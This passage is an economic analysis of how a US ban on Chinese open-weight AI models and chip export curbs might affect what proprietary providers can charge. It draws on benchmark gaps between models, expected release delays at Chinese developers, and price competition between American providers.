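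For difficult work, the best legal open-weight substitute would be weaker. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and Ergo by 45. If differences in success rates were proportional to these gaps, the most a customer would pay above the open-weight price would rise by about 45%. For example, a provider that could charge 50 cents extra per task when competing with Kimi could charge about 73 cents extra when competing with Ergo.

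Proprietary companies might not be able to collect all of that, because they compete with one another. Customers who find Fable too expensive can still buy GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenAI did not change Luna's price when DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash. Customers outside the United States could keep using Chinese models, and American providers would need to charge them less or lose them. A ban would matter most if the American companies stopped undercutting each other, since the cheapest outside alternative would already be gone.

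The chip rule could loosen the limit more slowly and in every country. Moonshot expects its usual six-month gap between major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model starts 64 days behind, as K3.1 Pro did, the average lag would be about five months with releases every six months and about eight with releases every 12. Releases from other developers in between would shorten both lags, but the rule also affects other Chinese developers.

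Neither measure would remove the models that people have already downloaded. If K3.1 Pro can do a company's work today, the company could keep running it outside any country that banned it, at a cost that would fall as chips improved. Proprietary providers would be able to charge more for new abilities, and to charge more to customers whose governments had banned open-weight models.
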